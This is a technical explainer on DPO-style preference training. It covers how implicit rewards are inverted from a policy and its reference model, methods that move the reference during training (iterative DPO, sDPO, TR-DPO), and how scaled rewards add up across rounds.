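# Moving reference models in preference training, and what reward can be read back afterwards

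## What is a reference model, and how can a reward be read from it?

A language model gives a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Preference training shifts the policy towards responses that people, or another model used in their place, rate more highly. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Most preference-training methods penalise the policy being trained for departing from a second policy, called the reference model. In the standard recipe, the reference model is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which preference training starts.

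The penalty is a safeguard. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for it. A learned reward is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy trained on that reward without a penalty could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also ties the trained policy to the reference by a known formula, so someone who has both models can invert the formula to get a reward that explains the difference between them.

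People want that reward mainly for auditing. The objective a model learns in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is hard to inspect directly, so *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it to check whether training favoured shortcuts over good answers. The reward can also save computation. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses rewards read from existing models to predict what training on a new reward would produce.

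### The objective and its optimum

Let r(x,y) be the specified reward, the one the trainer supplies. For each prompt the trainer looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

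The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy π to the reference over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a β near zero lets it put almost all its probability on the highest-reward response.

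The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives line by line. Since the KL term is itself an average over responses from π, both terms fit under one average, E[r − β log(π/π_ref)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of E[log(π/π_ref) − r/β]. Now define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

so that π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z(x) sums to one over responses and is a proper policy. Call it π*. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The choice of π has no effect on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments coincide. The optimum is therefore

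π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β) and then renormalises. This operation is called a tilt, so training to the optimum tilts the reference model by the reward. The following example shows the arithmetic for a prompt with only three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
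|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

Here Z is 2.79 and its logarithm is 1.027. Response B has a positive reward, but its probability still fell slightly because C's rose so much.

### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives the inversion:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

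The β log-ratio is the implicit reward, and anyone who can compute a response's probability under both models can compute it. The remaining term in the reward, β log Z(x), depends only on the prompt. In the table this term is 1.027, and adding it to each log-ratio recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

An outsider cannot add β log Z(x), because computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response and the reward itself, which is unknown. Measuring the two models in other ways would not help either. If the trainer had added 10 to the reward of every response to this prompt, each factor exp(r/β) would grow in the same proportion, Z(x) would grow with them, and the optimal policy would not change. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards share one optimal policy. They also show that each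 class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member that is a pure β log-ratio, the one for which Z(x) equals 1 on every prompt. The implicit reward read off the models is that member.

The inversion therefore gives only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. It cannot be used to compare rewards across prompts, and the sign of a log-ratio has no meaning on its own, as response B shows. Hamidieh and colleagues remove the prompt-only term by centring, which means subtracting the average reward over the sampled responses to a prompt from each of their rewards, and doing the same for the log-ratios. In the table, centring turns both the rewards and the log-ratios into −1, 0 and 1.

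### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Trainers seldom have a numerical reward to begin with. They have comparisons: for prompt x, a person or a model chose response y_w over response y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two kinds of data by assuming that

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Classical RLHF fits a separate reward model to the comparisons on this assumption. It then maximises the penalised objective by reinforcement learning, which requires sampling responses from the policy throughout training.

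Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Its derivation substitutes the inverted formula for r in the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the term that nobody could compute drops out. With the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown optimum, maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices means minimising

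L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

where the average runs over the comparisons in the dataset. Training pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up relative to that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current implicit reward ranks the wrong way round. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this: fitting the policy fits a reward at the same time. The read-out costs almost nothing during training. In the standard code that Lambert reproduces, the program logs the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses as a diagnostic, using log-probabilities from a frozen reference that the trainer can compute once and store.

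The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so training can reduce it without making the chosen response more probable. Lambert points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more. A negative implicit reward on a chosen response is therefore common and is not evidence that the training data disfavoured it.

### What the inversion assumes

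For any trained policy and any reference that gives every response some probability, β times their log-ratio is a reward for which the trained policy is exactly optimal. Whether it is also the reward the trainer specified depends on β, the reference, how training went and which responses we consider.

If β is unknown, the scale of the reward can't be determined. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1 produce the same policy as rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 2, so we can recover the ranking of responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. The same ambiguity exists in inverse reinforcement learning, the wider study of inferring rewards from behaviour. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) resolve it by setting the counterpart of β to one by convention. Even when β is known, it may not be possible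 to recover the reward in its original units. For example, Hamidieh and colleagues trained some of their models with DPO on pairs that they had ranked by a numerical reward, and this method discards the reward's scale.

Using the wrong reference distorts the reading more. If an auditor uses some other policy π′ in place of π_ref, the reading is off by β log(π_ref/π′), which varies from response to response and so does not cancel when two responses are compared. In the earlier table, the true gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, but an auditor who assumes a uniform reference would get 0.49 and 0.59. With other numbers, the order of the responses could also change.

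The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimum and that the optimum could be any conceivable policy. Training can stop before the optimum, but even a run that fully minimises its loss can miss it, because a real network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data. They construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference, and a model with a single parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the first and lowers the second, so the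 implicit reward ranks the best response last. This can happen even without noise or a shortage of data. The example has one parameter and large models have billions, so it doesn't show how often they come near this failure.

The remaining condition is coverage, which formally means that the reference model must give every response in question a positive probability. Language models nearly always do. In practice, though, a dataset contains a tiny share of the possible responses, and the log-ratio of a response unlike any of them reflects how the network generalised more than anything the trainer specified. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) has a comparable requirement in theory outside language models. Its error bound holds only if the observed behaviour sufficiently covers the actions used for comparison, and the bound loosens as that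 coverage decreases.

A reward can be read quite accurately under favourable conditions. Beigi and colleagues used only samples, not probabilities. They trained a separate network to pick out one response from the aligned model among several from the baseline, a task in which the prompt-only term again cancels. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or better across their configurations, and policies trained on the reconstructions scored within two percentage points of an even win rate against the originals. Even in these experiments, which had one baseline and one aligned model, the team does not claim to recover the exact training reward, because several rewards can induce the same policy. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) represents this ambiguity by reporting a probability distribution over rewards, which is wide where the behaviour fits many of them.

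### Rewards for single tokens

A model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. The log-ratio of a whole response is therefore a sum of token log-ratios, and it is tempting to read β times each of them as the reward for that token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the quantity is. Write s for the text so far, a for the next token and s′ for the text once a is in place. At the optimum,

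β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where V*(s) is the value of the text so far: the most reward, net of the penalty, that any policy can expect to collect from there on. (A Q-function, in the paper's subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", gives the expected future total after a particular next token, and the model's raw output scores play that part.) Summed over a response, the values cancel between neighbouring tokens until only the prompt's own value is left, and this equals β log Z(x), the familiar prompt-only term.

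Within a response they do not cancel. If Φ is any function of the text so far, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every token's reward, where s and s′ are the text before and after that token, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This change is called shaping in reinforcement learning, and token log-ratios determine token rewards only up to shaping. Once the scale is fixed, shaping is the only remaining ambiguity, as van der Laan and colleagues explain for a broader class of decision problems.

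*From r to Q* gives an example that shows the consequence. It takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changes the salary and the seniority of the position, and computes the token rewards under a DPO-trained model. The two errors stood out. This is only one example, but it suggests that token rewards could help locate faults in an answer. However, we cannot tell from the token log-ratios whether a trainer penalised each error where it occurred or only marked down the finished summary. Both would produce the same pattern, because the value of the text drops as soon as an error appears.

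The discussion so far assumes a single, fixed reference model. Iterative DPO, trust-region DPO and self-rewarding loops replace the reference during training. The final model is then a tilt of a reference that was itself a tilt of an earlier one, and someone who downloads it may have only the starting model to compare it with. What reward can the inversion still recover in that case?

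## How and why do training methods move the reference?

A preference-training run can update its data, its reference model, or both as it proceeds. To update the data, the trainer samples new responses from the current policy and gets a judge to compare them, instead of reusing a dataset collected earlier. Papers often group both kinds of update under "iterative" or "online" training, but they are separate choices. New data alone changes only which responses the policy learns about, while a new reference changes what the loss measures the policy against and so removes the single fixed model that the inversion needs.

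Preference training can renew the reference model, the response pairs, both or neither. Ordinary offline DPO renews neither. Online DPO with AI feedback, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, renews only the pairs. During training, the policy writes two responses to each prompt and a separate language model picks the better one, while the starting model remains the reference. sDPO and TR-DPO renew only the reference. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) split an existing dataset into parts, trained on one part after another, and used the model from each step as the reference for the next. TR-DPO, a trust-region variant of DPO, renews the reference within a single pass over fixed data. Iterative DPO in its usual form renews both the reference and the pairs, as do two related methods from 2024. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced, the policy also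 judges its own responses. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) needs no judge because it uses human-written answers as the chosen responses and the previous model's answers as the rejected ones.

| Method | New responses from the policy? | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | Starting model throughout |
| Online DPO with AI feedback | Yes, continuously | Starting model throughout |
| sDPO | No, only the next part of the dataset | Model from the previous step |
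| TR-DPO | No | Moves during training, by soft or hard updates |
| Iterative DPO (usual form) | Yes, every round | Model from the previous round |
| Self-rewarding training | Yes, every round | Model from the previous round, in the usual set-up |
| SPIN | Only the rejected responses | Model from the previous round |

A method's name does not settle which row it belongs in. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes iterative online DPO as rounds of training, each with a new dataset generated by the current model, but defines the reference in its loss as fixed. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, use nearly the same name for a procedure whose reference is the previous round's policy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) rebuilds its preference pairs in every epoch and describes the reference as the frozen model "at initialization", which most naturally means the start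 of the whole run but could also mean the start of each epoch. These differences in training history matter to anyone who later wants to read a reward from the checkpoints.

### One round of iterative DPO

In the usual form, round t runs as follows.

1. The trainer freezes a copy of π_(t−1) as the reference.
2. The policy π_(t−1) generates several candidate responses to each training prompt.
3. A judge, which may be a person, a reward model or another language model, scores the candidates. The trainer pairs a better one with a worse one.
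4. Training minimises the DPO loss on these pairs, starting from the weights of π_(t−1). At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whatever the data.
5. The result is π_t. It replaces the reference, and the next round begins.

Fu and Xue ran the procedure at a small scale. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 example answers from a public dataset of helpful dialogue, then ran three rounds of DPO on 12,000 prompts with β = 0.1. The first round used the dataset's human comparisons. After each round, the current policy generated new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored them. To imitate unreliable judges, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a set fraction of the pairs. GPT-4.1-nano then compared each model's outputs with those of the fine-tuned starting model, and the figures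 are win rates in percent.

| Pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels the policy improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of the labels swapped, it peaked in round 2 and then got worse. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to accumulating errors. In their account, a round that learns from wrong labels produces a biased policy, which becomes the next reference, and the next round then penalises departures from it. The last two rows, with 50% and 70% swapped, add little to this argument. At 50% the labels carry no information, and at 70% most of them favour the worse response, so a policy that learned them faithfully ought to get worse.

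The last column comes from their remedy, which replaces the previous policy with a merged reference, a weighted average of the parameters of the models so far, with the averaging weights fitted to preference data. It gained 8.7 points in the third round with 10% of labels swapped and 6.9 points with none swapped, so label noise can't be the whole reason the latest policy makes a poor reference. The comparison doesn't include a run that keeps the starting model as the reference while renewing the data, so it leaves open whether iterative DPO should draw on models from further back than one round or should not move the reference at all.

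Kim and colleagues' experiment has the opposite design, with moving references and no new responses. They trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model first on about 12,000 preference pairs from one source, then on about 60,000 from another. The model averaged 74.31 on four standard benchmarks, against 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the pairs at once. The moving reference may not explain this gain by itself, because the data also went from easy to hard, where "easy" meant that the starting model already tended to rank the pairs correctly. When Kim and colleagues split the data at random instead, still moving the reference between steps, the score was 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO. Most of the gain therefore seems to need the ordering. The moving reference may still contribute in combination with the ordering, since they did not test ordered data with a fixed reference.

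### TR-DPO: moving the reference within a run

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, the method that isolates the reference most cleanly. It leaves the data and the loss unchanged and changes only the reference as training proceeds. The method has two versions.

The soft update acts after every optimisation step. Writing θ for the policy's weights and θ_ref for the reference's, it sets

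θ_ref ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ_ref

with α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The update mixes weights, and a mixture of weights is in general neither an average of the two models' probabilities nor an average of their log-probabilities, which will matter for the algebra. The hard update leaves the reference alone for τ steps, then overwrites it with a copy of the current policy, and repeats.

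How far the reference lags behind the policy can differ greatly between the soft and hard updates. Under the soft update, the reference is a weighted average of past policies, with weight α(1 − α)^k on the policy from k steps ago, so the average lag is (1 − α)/α steps. At α = 0.6, one of the recommended settings, that is two thirds of a step, and the reference is almost the current policy. The loss then restrains the policy's most recent movement but barely limits its total distance from the starting model. Under a hard update with τ = 512, the lag grows from zero to 512 steps, then drops back to zero.

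#### The curvature argument

Gorbatovski and colleagues move the reference to address overoptimisation, the tendency of a policy to get worse as it moves far from its reference. When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the lost probability goes to other responses, including ones unlike anything in the dataset. The paper calls these out-of-domain responses, and the comparisons contain no information about their quality.

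The argument then turns to how the loss behaves as training advances. Let m be the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. The paper works with s = −m. The gradient of the loss on a pair carries the factor σ(s), and the second derivative, which describes the curvature of the loss, is

E[ σ(s)·∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s))·∇s ∇sᵀ ]

At the start the gap m is 0, so σ(s) is 0.5 and σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) is 0.25. Both factors fall to about 0.1 at a gap of 2 and below 0.02 at a gap of 4, so the loss surface flattens. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that once a run has begun to lower the probability of the responses in its data, this flattening makes the decline hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference sets every gap to zero and restores both factors to their initial values.

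The same algebra can also be read as a reason not to reset the reference. A fading gradient is also how DPO stops, because a pair adds little to training once the policy separates it by a wide enough margin over the reference. A reset removes that stopping point and lets the policy separate similar pairs again from its new position. Only experiments can show whether this helps a stalled run or overtrains a finished one.

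The paper's first test is a toy problem in which a tiny recurrent network picks one of three actions at each step of a short sequence. The network first learned to imitate three sequences, then trained for 200 epochs on a single preference between two of them. The paper counts seven other sequences as out-of-domain. Over 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved some probability onto those seven. With a soft reference update at α = 0.6, or a hard one every 8 steps, their probability fell and that of the preferred sequence rose. Of the two other reference-based losses tested, IPO behaved like DPO, but KTO showed no overoptimisation even with a fixed reference. The example confirms that the proposed effect can happen, but training on one pair 200 times is such an extreme case of overfitting that it can't show how common the effect is.

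#### Results on Pythia models

For the main comparisons, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on helpful and harmless dialogue (Anthropic-HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). GPT-4 compared each TR-DPO model with ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts, both at β = 0.05. In a sweep on the smallest model, α of 0.5 to 0.6 and τ = 512 looked best. Shorter intervals did worse. With τ = 64 on the dialogue task, TR-DPO won 29.6% of comparisons and lost 51.0%. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, at the recommended settings.

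| Model size | Update | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Soft, α = 0.6 | +10.0 | +4.6 |
| 2.8B | Hard, τ = 512 | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| 6.9B | Soft, α = 0.6 | −5.6 | −7.8 |
| 6.9B | Hard, τ = 512 | +2.2 | +8.4 |
| 12B | Soft, α = 0.6 | +4.0 | −1.2 |
| 12B | Hard, τ = 512 | +5.2 | −3.6 |

The 8.4 points cited in the paper's summary are 49.4% wins minus 41.0% losses. TR-DPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of the twelve comparisons. The soft update lost on both tasks at 6.9B, and both versions lost on summaries at 12B. With 500 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about four points, so 8.4 is roughly two standard errors from zero, and most of the other differences are within one or two. The paper's ablation also gives an idea of how noisy these margins are. For the 2.8B hard update on dialogue, it reports 41.8% wins and 34.2% losses, a margin of 7.6 points, where the main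 table has 3.0 for what appears to be the same setting.

The results for τ = 512 are also hard to reconcile with the reported settings. With a batch size of 128 and one pass over the data, the dialogue run has about 1,256 steps and the summary run about 573. The reference would then move twice on dialogue and only once on summaries, about 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate had decayed to about an eighth of its peak. Yet for summaries at 6.9B, hard updates have a margin of 14.3 points with IPO and 15.0 with KTO in the same table, well outside the noise. Either a single late reset has a surprisingly large effect or those runs were longer than the listed settings imply. In both cases, these figures do not come from a policy that passed through many references.

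#### Results on Llama 3

The experiments on Llama 3 8B moved the reference much more often, with α = 0.8 or τ = 32. The second setting resets the reference about 14 times in one pass over the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The "Base" experiments started from the pretrained model, which was fine-tuned on public conversations before preference training. The "Instruct" experiments started from the released instruction-following model. That model generated eight responses to each prompt, and a small ranking model chose the best and the worst to form a pair. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

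| Training | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The 9.5-point gain on Base (15.1 with IPO in place of DPO) is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard errors are below one point. But the comparison favours TR-DPO, because the DPO figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up the team copied, and because α = 0.8 and τ = 32 are the values that scored best in a sweep on AlpacaEval 2 itself. At α of 0.1 or 0.2, TR-DPO scored slightly below DPO. On Instruct, the gains were about 3 points on one benchmark and between 0 and 2 on the other.

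The best settings differ widely between the two model families. An interval of τ = 64 steps hurt the 2.8B Pythia model but helped Llama 3, which did best at τ = 32. The team left out α = 0.9 and intervals shorter than 16 steps because both training and generation broke down at these extremes.

#### Quality against distance from the starting model

Plotting quality against KL divergence from the starting model is the more informative test of the overoptimisation claim. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8B model on dialogue at several values of β, with and without moving references. They measured each policy's divergence and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the starting model, the methods were about equal. Further away, ordinary DPO got worse, while the TR-DPO policies maintained their quality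 and reached a higher peak.

The curves in this comparison differ, so moving the reference does more than lower β indirectly. β alone is also a poor guide to such a run, since the two methods reached equal divergence from the starting model at different values, 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO. At that divergence, the TR-DPO policy gave higher probability to both chosen and rejected responses than the DPO policy did, which is consistent with less probability having shifted to other responses. The evidence comes from one small model on one task, with a single automated judge.

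These results date from 2024 and come from models that were modest even then. Later papers have adopted the idea more often than they have retested it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents TR-DPO as the cure for a "stale" reference, on the grounds that the penalty grows as the policy improves until it dominates the loss. The DPO loss has no separate penalty term, so the stalling must come from the fading gradient described above. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) resets the reference between easy, medium and hard stages of training for a similar reason, so that the divergence starts again from zero at each stage. The main later evidence on the question is Fu and Xue's noisy-label results, which count against always using the latest policy as the reference.

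### References that move by default

The reference can also change without the trainer deciding to change it. The standard recipe copies the reference from the model that a run starts with, so supervised fine-tuning before DPO changes the reference. Starting a second DPO run from the output of the first also changes it, even if the person running it thinks of it as more of the same training.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies DPO on one preference dataset after another. The first stage uses the initial model as its reference, and the second uses the model the first produced, to match how people fine-tune in sequence in practice. Different organisations can also run different stages. In the Instruct experiments above, Meta had already trained the "starting model" on human feedback, so TR-DPO's first reference contained the effects of that training.

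When training uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, the reference may not move between runs. A program can save memory by switching the adapter off to compute the reference's probabilities, which leaves the original model. If a second run continues training the same adapter this way, the reference is still the original model. Merging the first adapter into the model before the second run makes the merged model the reference instead. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* avoids the ambiguity by loading the first stage's final adapter as the reference for the second.

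Updates within a run, by contrast, need a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a TR-DPO option with two parameters, the number of steps between updates and the mixing weight. These cover both of the paper's versions, since an interval of one step gives the soft update and a weight of 1 gives the hard update. A reference page titled *dpo trainer* lists the option as off by default and incompatible with adapters and with reference log-probabilities computed in advance. The second restriction is unavoidable because each update replaces the reference that the stored probabilities came from.

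EasyDeL, another training library, also leaves syncing off by default. Its presets sync the reference every 64 steps with a weight of 0.9. If the weight is defined as in the paper, this is nearly a hard update with τ = 64, which did clearly worse than DPO on the small Pythia model but beat it by 6 points on Llama 3. Turning syncing on with these presets could therefore give better or worse results than DPO.

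### The case for a fixed reference

The strongest evidence that a reference is useful comes from Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They varied how strongly the reference constrains the policy, removed it, and swapped in different ones, mostly on two 7-billion-parameter models scored on AlpacaEval 2. They never moved a reference during training, so their results are only indirect evidence about moving it.

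Weakening the constraint helped up to a point and then hurt abruptly. For the first model, based on Mistral 7B, the score rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at β = 0.005. The second, Tulu 2 7B, peaked at 10.5 with β = 0.02 and produced degenerate text at β = 0.005. Scores rose partly because a weaker constraint let DPO correct more of the reference's mistakes. Before DPO, the Mistral-based model gave the better response of a pair the higher probability only 43.5% of the time. Training raised this to 49.5% at β = 0.1 and to 60.5% at β = 0.01. The drawback of a weak constraint was that a few tokens changed probability enormously, above all the token that ends a response, which became rarer and made outputs longer.

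Removing the reference gave worse results than keeping it. Liu and colleagues replaced the log-ratio in the loss with the policy's own log-probability, which amounts to using a uniform reference. With its best β, this version scored 12.8 on the Mistral-based model, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its outputs were about twice as long.

Their third experiment gives some support to the other side. Using a more capable model as the reference raised the Mistral-based model's score to 20.3, but only when the reference was a later model built on the same base. With Llama 3 70B, which is much stronger but unrelated, the score was 15.4, lower than when the model served as its own reference. Tulu 2 ended up worse than before training with a Mistral-based reference, while Llama 3 70B, which comes from the same family as Tulu 2, helped slightly. A policy from an earlier round of the same run is about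 as closely related to the model being trained as a reference can be. If poor compatibility limits the benefit of a stronger reference, moving references should avoid that limit, provided that the rounds make the policy stronger.

Kim and colleagues found a case where that proviso fails. For each model on its own, they measured the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. On the second dataset, the starting model averaged −38.6 and the model from their first step −25.1, so both favored the rejected responses on average. The model that had trained on those pairs averaged +84.4. They interpret the jump as overfitting and warn against using such a model as the reference for the same data, which is what happens when a trainer moves the reference and then makes another pass over the old pairs.

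The results favour some constraint, though the direct tests of it used mainly models of around 7 billion parameters. TR-DPO's breakdown with very frequent updates is consistent with Liu and colleagues' breakdown at very small β. The results do not establish that the reference has to be the starting model. On fixed data, Gorbatovski and colleagues' plot suggests that a reference that follows the policy at a distance can do better. The original reason for the penalty is still a reason not to let the reference move too far, because comparisons are informative about responses like those in the data, and each reset lets the policy move further from them. Collecting new responses from the current policy would ease that problem, if the judge is reliable. None of these experiments compares the starting model with the latest policy as reference while collecting new responses in both cases and tuning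 β separately for each.

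## What does the final policy add up to?

If every round of training reaches its optimum, each round tilts the policy that the previous round produced, and multiplying the starting model by all of these tilts gives the final policy. Real rounds often stop short of the optimum, so this describes the ideal case.

### Scaled rewards add

In round t the trainer specifies a reward r_t and a penalty strength β_t, and the reference is π_(t−1). The first round gives

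π_1(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp(r_1(x,y)/β_1) / Z_1(x)

where Z_1(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The second round multiplies this by exp(r_2/β_2) and divides by its own normaliser, Z_2(x). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so π_2 is π_0 · exp(r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2) / (Z_1·Z_2). If the pattern holds after t−1 rounds, round t adds r_t/β_t to the exponent and Z_t to the denominator, and the pattern holds after t rounds as well. By induction,

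π_T(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp( r_1(x,y)/β_1 + … + r_T(x,y)/β_T ) / ( Z_1(x) · … · Z_T(x) )

The denominator depends only on the prompt, so the final policy is a single tilt of the starting model in which each round's reward is divided by that round's β. Halving β_t doubles the weight of round t. If all rounds share one β, the final policy is the optimum for the cumulative reward, r_1 + … + r_T, at that β. Otherwise, it is the optimum for a weighted sum in which rounds with weaker penalties count for more.

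The final policy depends on a sum, so the order of the terms does not affect it. Curriculum methods, however, rely on presenting easy pairs before hard ones. Kim and colleagues' gain from that ordering must come from something the formula leaves out, such as rounds that stop early or a network that generalises differently from different starting points. The formula also keeps π_0 as a factor, so a response with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability after any number of rounds.

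*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* already proves this result by the same induction for a constant β, and the same proof works when β varies. The paper applies the formula to a loss with several terms, and uses r_t for an "effective reward" that accounts for them all. Some of those loss terms compare the same response under two different images. The image is part of the prompt, so the prompt-only term does not cancel there, and the formula fits ordinary DPO better than it fits the paper's method.

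Reinforcement learning has an older version of this result, which uses estimates of each action's value in place of the reward. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) compares the usual KL penalty with a broader family of penalties. Under the KL penalty, a policy depends on the uniform average of all past estimates. Under the broader family, it also depends on products of estimates from different rounds. Simple addition therefore depends on the KL penalty and would not hold under another one.

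The formula would hold for any run if r_t meant the implicit reward of round t, β_t·log(π_t/π_(t−1)), because the intermediate policies would cancel from the sum. It is informative only when r_t is the specified reward, and it then needs the assumption about reaching the optimum.

### Two rounds worked through

This hypothetical example uses the three responses and starting probabilities from the earlier table. Round 1 uses β = 0.1 and doubles B's weight relative to the others. Round 2 uses β = 0.5, halves B's weight, and quadruples C's.

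| Response | π_0 | Round 1 factor | π_1 | Round 2 factor | π_2 | Overall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1 | 0.385 | 1 | 0.3125 | 1 |
| B | 0.300 | 2 | 0.462 | 1/2 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| C | 0.200 | 1 | 0.154 | 4 | 0.5000 | 4 |

The normalisers are 1.3 and about 1.23, and their product is 1.6. Multiplying π_0 by the overall factors (1, 1, 4) and dividing by 1.6 gives π_2 without computing π_1.

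If A's reward is set to zero in each round, a factor of 2 at β = 0.1 corresponds to a reward of 0.1·log 2, or 0.069, for B. In round 2 the rewards are −0.347 for B and 0.693 for C. B's penalty in round 2 is five times its bonus in round 1, but β is also five times as large, so the two cancel exactly. A single round that rewarded C and gave A and B zero reward would have produced the same final policy.

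### One reward, counted T times

If every round has the same reward r and the same β, the exponent is T·r/β. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also notes. T rounds at β therefore produce the same policy as one round at β/T. If the rounds share a reward but have different values of β, the inverses add: 1/β_eff = 1/β_1 + … + 1/β_T.

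In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state this result as a theorem and call β/K the effective temperature, where K is the number of rounds. They study training in which a program determines the reward by checking the model's output, such as its answer to a mathematics problem. They identify the sequence of rounds with KL policy mirror descent, a standard method that repeatedly improves a policy while penalising divergence from its previous version, and they do not claim that the identity itself is new.

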